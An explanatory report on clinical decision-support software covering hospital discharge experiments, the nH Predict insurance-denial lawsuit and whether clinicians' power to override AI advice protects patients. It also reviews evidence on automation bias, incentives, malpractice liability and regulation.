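After adjustment for differences among patients and participants, the opt-out version shortened stays by about 0.9 days compared with records alone. Stays were about 0.4 days shorter with the opt-in version, but that difference could be due to chance. Readmissions of high-risk patients fell by 4.5 percentage points with the opt-out version, while the change across all patients was small and inconclusive.

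This is fairly good evidence that the opt-out version changed decisions. It is weaker evidence that the switch from opt-in to opt-out caused the change, because the difference in earnings between those two groups was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The opt-out group also faced two changes, a new default and a request for reasons. A hospital that wanted only to make physicians think harder could ask for reasons without changing the default.

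Participants may have accepted the recommendation just to avoid the extra screen. But with the opt-out version, stays were also about half a day shorter for patients whom participants discharged on "Physician Judgment" days, when there was no recommendation. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the opt-out version made people pay more attention to the charts and risk estimates. That is plausible, but the version also affected which patients were still in the hospital on those days, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

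A more serious limitation is that the experiment could not test whether the advice was right. When a participant discharged a patient, the researchers used the software's own model to determine the patient's chance of readmission. If the model had overlooked a danger, such as a patient's inability to manage her medicines at home, the error would not have shown up in the results. A participant who understood the software's estimates well was bound to do well. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests only whether people use the information, and they planned a hospital trial to test the rest.

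The same problem affects another finding from the experiment. Participants who discharged low- or medium-risk patients earlier than the software recommended had more readmissions, while those who waited longer did not have clearly fewer. This mostly confirms that the recommendations fit the model behind them, whereas in a hospital it would suggest that the software had found about the right day.

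The laboratory setting changed the length of stay more than the software did. The 30 real patients had stayed for an average of 10 days, but participants who had only the records discharged them after an average of 7.8. The participants didn't have to find a nursing facility, wait for an insurer's approval or arrange a ride home. If such delays account for much of a real stay, better advice to the physician will have less effect than the experiment suggests.

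Crowding made decisions worse. With the 45-day limit, 11.9% of discharges led to a readmission, compared with 7.8% without it, although the average stay did not clearly change. The resident physicians, who took part only without the limit, kept patients about a day longer than the students did, after adjustment, without clearly reducing readmissions. Only 20 residents took part, although they were closer than the students to the people who would use such software. After finishing the research, Cox and colleagues founded a company that might have future business interests in healthcare.

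Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues studied payment separately in a laboratory experiment, *Incentivizing cost-effective reductions in hospital readmission rates* (2016), which tested a bonus for good performance and a bundled payment. Both met Medicare's performance goals cost-effectively, and the bundled payment shortened stays the most without changing the probability of readmission. Although a bundle makes the hospital pay for readmissions, the hospital in the invented example above still loses money on the extra day, because the day costs more than it saves. The researchers also found that their software supported good discharge decisions under bundled payment.

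### Patients who wanted to leave and patients who did not

Records leave out much of what patients tell their physicians. Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, added these conversations to the experiment by hiring actors trained to play patients who had had major abdominal surgery. The researchers randomly assigned 38 medical students to work with or without the software, and each student examined eight of these patients.

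Every patient's medical record was real, but the actor followed one of two scripts. An eager patient looked well, walked the hallway easily and had plenty of help at home. A reluctant patient looked disheveled, had no appetite and worried about being alone for much of the day. The same actor played the same patient with the other script in another session, so the researchers could separate the effects of the patient's attitude and her record.

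Students had less than four minutes per patient on the first simulated day and less than three after that, according to the instructions reproduced in *Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, a draft of the 2021 study by Cox, Leeds and colleagues. The students earned $15 for each patient who went home without a readmission.

The average stay was 8.1 days with the software and 8.8 without it. The patient's attitude mattered more, since students kept reluctant patients about two days longer than eager ones. Students with the software agreed with its recommendations 63% of the time, while students who never saw them made the same choices 59% of the time, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

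| Share of "Discharge Patient" recommendations that matched the student's decision | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant patients | 38% | 25% |
| Eager patients | 58% | 51% |

The software made a clearer difference for reluctant patients, but students still kept most of them in the hospital when it recommended discharge. Cox and colleagues conclude that the students neither ignored the software nor relied on it too much. The figures show that students used both sources of information. For example, without the software, students' odds of discharging an eager patient were 75% higher than those of participants in the earlier experiment who had seen only the record. With the software, the odds were 31% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues suggest that the software can protect patients who are too keen to leave. But this comparison is between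 two experiments, one in a computer laboratory and one with actors, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

The claim about overreliance goes further than the evidence. As in the first experiment, the software's model determined each patient's risk of readmission, so the researchers had no independent way to identify wrong advice. They could see that students often disagreed with the advice, but not whether the advice was wrong in those cases.

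The two scripts also didn't help predict the outcome, because a reluctant patient was no more likely to come back than an eager patient with the same record who left on the same day. In a hospital, the woman who can't get out of bed and has nobody at home may well be at higher risk. A student would then have good reason to trust her account over the software, but doing so brought no benefit in the experiment. When the study appeared, Cox and colleagues were still developing a version that could work with live records, which they needed before a trial on hospital wards.

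### What nH Predict is for

The best-known dispute about a predicted discharge date concerns nursing facilities and a tool called nH Predict. Its maker, naviHealth, is a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans. According to STAT, the tool compares a patient with millions of earlier patients on facts such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, then estimates how long she will need care and when she could leave.

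This is a prediction of length of stay, but Medicare coverage depends on the patient's present condition. Medicare covers a limited period in a nursing facility if a patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. If the woman still needs daily skilled therapy on day 18, she meets that requirement, even though similar patients usually left on day 17.

Medicare Advantage plans must follow the same rules and consider each patient's circumstances. Medicare's administrators told plans in February 2024 guidance that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end post-acute coverage based on the prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition and establish that she no longer qualifies.

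UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff, families and facilities plan care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Critics say the predicted date often determines when payment stops. Even if a physician makes every coverage decision, the prediction can still have a large effect, because it can determine when the physician looks at the case.

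Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted last day, and 40 of them no longer need daily skilled care. Without a prediction, the plan would have reviewed all 100 four days later. If a physician reviews all of them on the predicted day and ends coverage only for those 40, the prediction shortens 40 stays without causing a wrong decision. If she also ends coverage for ten of the other 60 because the date has arrived, those ten decisions are wrong. In both cases, the records would show that a physician approved each decision, so they can't be used to tell whether the software was only a guide.

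### The Lokken lawsuit

In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians' judgment to deny care that patients' plans should have covered. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), a March 9 order about which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, explains why the remaining claims are narrower than the public argument. The judge, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, had found that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. He allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians"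 would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth broke those terms. Proving that a prediction was inaccurate would not be enough if a physician had really made the decision. If no physician had, UnitedHealth might not be able to defend itself by showing that the prediction was accurate.

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of the exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. The order of March 2026 then gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

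| Subject | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims | UnitedHealth must produce documents going back to January 2017 |
| Development and use of nH Predict | It must produce documents about design, purpose and use, but not the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool |
| Purchase of naviHealth | It must produce documents about the use of naviHealth for post-acute claims and any expected savings, but not its general financial records |
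| Staff incentives | It must produce documents about evaluation, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations |
| Oversight | It must produce its AI Review Board's documents about the tool and identify the board's members |

The staff incentives may be more informative than the source code, because the code could help show how nH Predict arrived at 17 days but not whether a coordinator could recommend an 18th day without getting into trouble. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota also wanted evidence about practices before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, because a change in denials, training or discipline then could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs.

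UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court put off deciding whether it does. An order to produce documents means the documents could be relevant, not that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege.

### Denials and successful appeals

The order cites an inquiry by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The subcommittee's majority staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests to approve post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022.

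The increase is large, but the figures can't show that nH Predict caused it. They cover requests for prior approval, whereas the tool is best known for predicting when a stay already under way will end. They also cover several kinds of post-acute care. UnitedHealth told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. UnitedHealth may also have changed its approval process in other ways during those years, and the pandemic makes 2020 a poor starting point.

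The lawsuit's most widely quoted allegation is that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure covers only the denials patients appealed, so it is not the algorithm's error rate, though some reports call it that. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, 20 of every 10,000 patients who receive a denial would appeal, and about 18 would win.

Those figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials. But a frail patient with a strong case may go home or pay the bill because she doesn't know how to appeal.

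Even a correct error rate for denials would not measure how often nH Predict is wrong. Appeal reviewers decide whether a patient was entitled to coverage, not whether the software correctly estimated the length of her stay, and they may see medical records that the insurer did not have. Estimating how often denials are wrong would require an independent physician to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The physician would also have to review similar cases that UnitedHealth decided without the tool to learn whether it contributes to the errors.

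Still, a very high reversal rate would be a bad sign. An insurer that loses nearly every reviewed case has good reason to check the rest.

### A case manager measured against the date

In November 2023 STAT reported on internal documents showing that naviHealth's target for staff that year was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired if they missed it. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool decides coverage, and the court has not ruled on what the target meant in practice. But a target that tight would make it hard for staff to treat the prediction as only a guide.

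For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Across 50 such patients, a case manager could exceed the projected total of 850 days by 8.5 days. One patient who develops an infection and needs ten more days would exceed that whole allowance. The case manager would then have to make up the difference by discharging other patients earlier than projected, whatever their condition.

Better predictions would not solve this, because recovery varies. Suppose the projections are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by about six days. A case manager with 50 patients would then be more than 1% over the projection about 42% of the time by chance alone. She could do her job perfectly and still miss the target, so she would have a strong reason to influence when patients leave.

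A case manager with a target based on the predicted discharge date has an interest in following the prediction even when she thinks it is wrong. Physicians using the software that Cox and colleagues built had a different incentive. They earned money when patients went home and stayed there, and nothing for agreeing with the software, so it was in their interest to overrule a recommendation they thought was wrong. In the opt-out version they had to enter reasons for disagreeing, which took a little time. The managerial pressure at Health Management Associates worked similarly to the case manager's target, although there the target was for admissions.

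A target like this can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose a man needs 20 days of therapy, the software predicts 17, and his coverage ends on day 17. If he goes home because he can't pay for the other three days, his recorded stay will match the prediction. If naviHealth later used such records to update the model, it would predict 17 days for patients like him, even though they need 20. Its estimates of what patients need could get worse even as it predicted their stays more accurately.

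Researchers could test for this by studying exactly when patients leave, as Einav and colleagues did with the payment threshold. If the forecast is good, many discharges should fall near the predicted day, but recovery alone is unlikely to produce a sharp jump on that day. If discharges jump on the predicted day for patients whose case managers have a target, but not for similar patients whose case managers never see the prediction, the date is probably helping to make the decision.

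## Does the power to override protect patients?

Companies that sell or use clinical software often say that it only advises and that a clinician makes the final decision. UnitedHealth says this about nH Predict, and product labels commonly warn clinicians not to let the software replace their judgment. Several laws rest on the same idea, which assumes that clinicians will usually notice when the software is wrong and will then be able to do something about it.

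### What an effective override requires

A clinician needs five things to protect a patient from a wrong recommendation. In each case below, one of them was missing or in doubt.

| What the clinician needs | A case where it was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|
| Time to check the advice | A triage nurse has a few minutes for each patient, and less when the department is full |
| Information that doesn't come from the software | A coder checks suggested codes against a note that the same software may have drafted |
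| The skill to spot the error | Endoscopists in Poland found fewer growths without AI after they had started using it |
| Authority to act | Melissa Beebe needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert |
| No penalty for being right against the software | Former naviHealth employees said they could lose their jobs if patients stayed longer than projected |

If each of the five is present 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be present only about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5 is 0.33). In practice they are probably absent at the same times, which would raise the overall figure but leave patients who arrive when the department is crowded with very little protection.

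Overriding also does harm when the software is right. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Clinicians reject 30 of the wrong ones and follow the other 20, but they also reject 95 of the right ones. They therefore make 115 mistakes (20 + 95), compared with 50 if they had followed every recommendation. Their overrides still protect patients overall if following a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one (95 / 30 ≈ 3.2).

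Experiments give little reason to assume that overrides do more good than harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently do better than the LLM alone. When they do no better, their changes to the LLM's answers introduce about as many errors as they correct. But catching a few fatal mistakes might justify many needless overrides.

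### Explanations, evidence and stated uncertainty

The most popular remedy is to show an explanation alongside the software's advice, but the results so far are inconsistent. Heat maps on X-rays did not clearly help clinicians resist a biased model, while Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists more than other formats. An explanation also comes from the same system as the advice, so it doesn't give the clinician the independent information she needs.

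*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with underlying evidence. The participants were 208 online workers, not clinicians. Each judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some got an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some neither. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

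Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This suggests that the people who most need to check the evidence are the least likely to look at it. How easy the evidence is to open also matters. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to click a link to see the evidence, and they clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

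Software can also show how uncertain it is. In the trial of 72 physicians described earlier, cues about the reliability of ChatGPT's advice raised scores by 7.6 points. A hospital would need to check such cues on its own patients, because a confidence of 90% is misleading if the advice given with it is right only 70% of the time.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) question whether software should recommend a decision. They worked with six intensive care teams and then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about difficult sepsis cases. The software offered eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case and what other physicians had done. Some kinds helped physicians resolve contradictory findings, and others prompted them to consider another treatment. The researchers suggest using such software for complex cases in which physicians have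 a lot of discretion. This is sensible, since advice on an easy case often repeats what the physician already knows. However, the study examined physicians' reasoning and did not measure patient outcomes.

### Asking for the clinician's judgment first

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the software's advice has thought about the case herself, but she may also become attached to her answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. Having clinicians answer first can therefore reduce overreliance and increase underreliance.

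In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if physicians consult AI before or after giving their own answers. They gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour each to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized for the study. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician disagreed and critique each diagnosis.

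| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This is some evidence against making clinicians answer first, at least with an AI that is usually right.

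The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's advice, so they may have improved partly because they looked at the case a second time. After they saw the advice, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. More importantly, Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. The trial shows that physicians can benefit from good advice in either order, but not which order better protects patients from bad advice.

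The trial also found that when the physician answered first, her answer influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to disregard her answer. In the 58 cases they checked, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, compared with 3% if it had not. A physician who gets her own idea back from the software may take it as independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

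### Rewards for accuracy and reminders of responsibility

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people can rely too much on AI even when they know exactly how accurate it is. Checking takes effort and accepting doesn't. In their model, a person accepts the AI's advice if:

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the person is right − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

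Suppose a physician working alone would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. If working alone takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 units, she accepts the AI's advice whenever its chance of being right is at least 90% − 1/10 = 80%. She therefore follows the AI, although her own answer would more likely be right. If the reward and penalty added up to 100 units, the threshold would be 89% and she would work the case out herself. A bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI can also offset the effort.

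Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 online workers, not clinicians, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. They all saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a bonus if they got it without accepting the AI's answer. The bonus was 3 pence on any image for one of these groups, and 6 pence for the other, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

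| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses clearly made people rely on the AI less, but the evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the 1-point gain as highly significant, but it amounts to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A gap that small between groups of 60 people would ordinarily be easy to get by chance. The 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it needs to be replicated. The targeted bonus also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on images where the AI usually beat them.

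Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then submitting the AI's answer. In the group with a bonus on every image, 45% of participants' behavior fitted this pattern on average, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches would come from honest agreement with the AI, but several participants openly described copying its answer. If a hospital paid nurses for independent triage decisions, some might likewise copy the AI's recommendation.

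A simpler idea is to remind clinicians that they are responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to different statements about who was responsible, and analyzed the results for 96 of them. For each of ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their diagnosis.

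Physicians told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those told nothing. Accuracy was 49.6% among physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, although that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy was highest, at 71.7%, among physicians who were reminded about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

The 12.5-point gain is imprecise (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) because each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu also did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Physicians with shared responsibility and those given timely reminders both changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but only the reminders improved accuracy, and the reason isn't clear. People might also start closing such reminders unread. Full responsibility made no visible difference,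 which is a reason to doubt that blame improves judgment.

### What a one-session trial can miss

All these experiments tested clinicians or other participants during a single task or session, so they could not detect any habituation, meaning a change in performance with long use.

Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of a tool after long use into two parts:

full effect = immediate effect on someone new to the tool + habituation

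Suppose a tool raises a new user's accuracy by 8 points, but two years of habit then lower it by 10. The net effect is a loss of 2 points, while a one-hour trial would have measured a gain of 8. A tool might also confuse people at first and help them once they have learned its weaknesses, in which case a hospital relying on a short trial would reject a useful tool.

Accuracy can fall with repeated use because clinicians gradually stop checking the advice or stop reading it. A hospital would need opposite remedies for these two problems, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing clinicians as well as measuring their results. They also warn against randomizing the advice patient by patient, because a clinician's decisions without the tool may reflect habits formed while using it. The triage trial suggested earlier, which randomizes shifts, has a similar weakness. To measure the full effect,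 researchers would need some nurses to work without the software throughout the trial.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks the use of AI in practice over about five years. It covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at an academic health system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. If the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area.

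In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stabilized. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could be learning or automation bias. If 12% of the flags were false all along, the radiologists may have learned to stop rejecting true ones. If 30% were false, by the second year they were accepting at least 18 false flags in every 100, and some patients may have taken blood thinners they didn't need. Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out either explanation.

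The researchers could also see how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time. Radiologists who looked at only 8% of alerts and those who looked at 45% both agreed 81% of the time, though the first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second examining it closely.

Later scans can't easily show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had reported a clot that the AI had not flagged, 54% of the patients scanned again within 30 days had no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

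### Liability for following advice and for rejecting it

In an American malpractice case, an injured patient generally has to show that the clinician provided worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. Following software is not an automatic defense, and ignoring it is not automatically negligent. From the clinician's side, the possibilities look like this:

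| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue | If the patient is harmed, the log shows that she had a warning |
| The advice is wrong | A harmed patient can argue that a competent clinician would have noticed | The patient avoids harm, and probably nobody finds out |

A clinician in doubt therefore has a legal reason to agree with the software, unless juries are equally hard on clinicians who follow bad advice.

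An experiment with mock jurors suggests that rejecting an AI's advice does not protect physicians from liability in the way that accepting it can. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection.

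In the study described earlier, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly if an AI had flagged it. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less harsh when they also learned the AI's error rates. A juror who knows that many flags are false can more easily see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. Hospitals that measure those rates would therefore give clinicians some protection when they override the AI.

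The way the radiologist used the AI also affected jurors' judgments. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which 282 people considered a similar missed bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after seeing the result, although he made the same mistake in each version. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would take longer but reduce liability. It might also help patients, but this experiment didn't test that, and a hospital could adopt double reading mainly to look better in court.

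Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out that court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability in some countries.

Courts have published few decisions on whether a clinician should have followed or rejected advice from modern AI, so there is little case law to compare with the experiments. Malpractice claims take years, and many end in settlements that create no precedent. The *Lokken* lawsuit concerns an insurer's promises about coverage, so it will not settle what a nurse or physician owes a patient when software gives advice. Clinicians have to guess how a court would treat them, and their employer's rules may influence them more than the law does.

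### What regulators ask of human oversight

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law passed in 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

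In January 2026, the FDA relaxed parts of its guidance on this test, for example for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Developers should still describe the software's inputs, methods and supporting evidence in plain language. The agency also considers urgent decisions a poor fit for the exemption, because a clinician may not have time to review anything.

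This test addresses two of the five requirements, information and time. Its weakness is that software can pass because clinicians could review the basis for its advice, even if they never do. The test also gives developers a commercial reason to describe clinicians as an effective check, because the exemption spares their software the FDA's scrutiny. If a clinician then has no time to review the basis for the advice, the patient is protected by neither her review nor the FDA's.

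The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, these requirements cover skill and authority better than the American test does. But being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled even physicians with AI training.

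These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage, but EU amendments that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. The new date for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover is August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and consider the patient's circumstances. The law doesn't regulate how hospitals use software for triage or discharge. Federal rules also largely displace state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the woman with pneumonia would depend mainly on Medicare's coverage rules.

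Requiring a physician to make the decision is useful because it prevents an insurer from issuing denials automatically. But it doesn't ensure that the physician spends more than a few seconds on each case or is free to disagree with the prediction. Penalizing clinicians for justified overrides may be the easiest way to make their authority worthless, and none of these American or European rules clearly forbids employers to do it.

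### A safeguard or a way of moving blame

Defenders of human review can point to cases where it works. In the sepsis study, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments far more often than they would have by copying the AI. Dermatology physicians nearly always kept a right answer when the AI's citations looked weak. On this view, better design would make these successes more common, for example by having the AI reach its answer independently of the clinician's and prompting her when the two answers differ.

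Critics reply that the clinician is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A developer can say that the physician made the decision, and a hospital can say that its nurse was free to override the alert. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate, which supports the critics. Holding clinicians responsible could also protect the people best able to fix the software or hire more staff from blame.

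The critics are probably right about a nurse who needs permission to disagree, or a case manager with a target that leaves almost no room for error. The defenders have a better case for a radiologist who can study the scan herself, reject the AI's finding and explain why. Adding a confidence score or a reminder would do little for the nurse unless her employer also changed the rules. In most hospitals the answer will differ from one tool to another, and to find out, the hospital would need records of:

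- the recommendation, the software version, and when the clinician saw it
- her own judgment beforehand, at least for a random sample of patients
- her final decision, her reasons for any override, and how long she had to decide
- how many patients she was responsible for at the time
- any permission she had to ask for, how long it took, and whether a supervisor refused it
- any effect of her overrides on her pay, ranking or discipline
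- what happened to the patient, whether she accepted the advice or not
- how long she had been using the tool, and how well she does on occasional cases without it

Independent reviewers should then judge a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without knowing what the clinician decided. They would need to estimate how serious each mistake was, because whether overrides do more good than harm depends on it. The hospital should keep these records out of individual performance scores, or clinicians will have a reason to enter whatever first judgment makes them look best.

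Comparing how often nurses catch wrong recommendations on different shifts would be especially useful. If they catch most of them on quiet nights but few on crowded evenings, they have the skill but lack the time, and adding a nurse would help more than adding a warning. If they recognize the errors but follow the advice anyway, the hospital should review its rules on overrides and what happened to the last person who overrode a recommendation.
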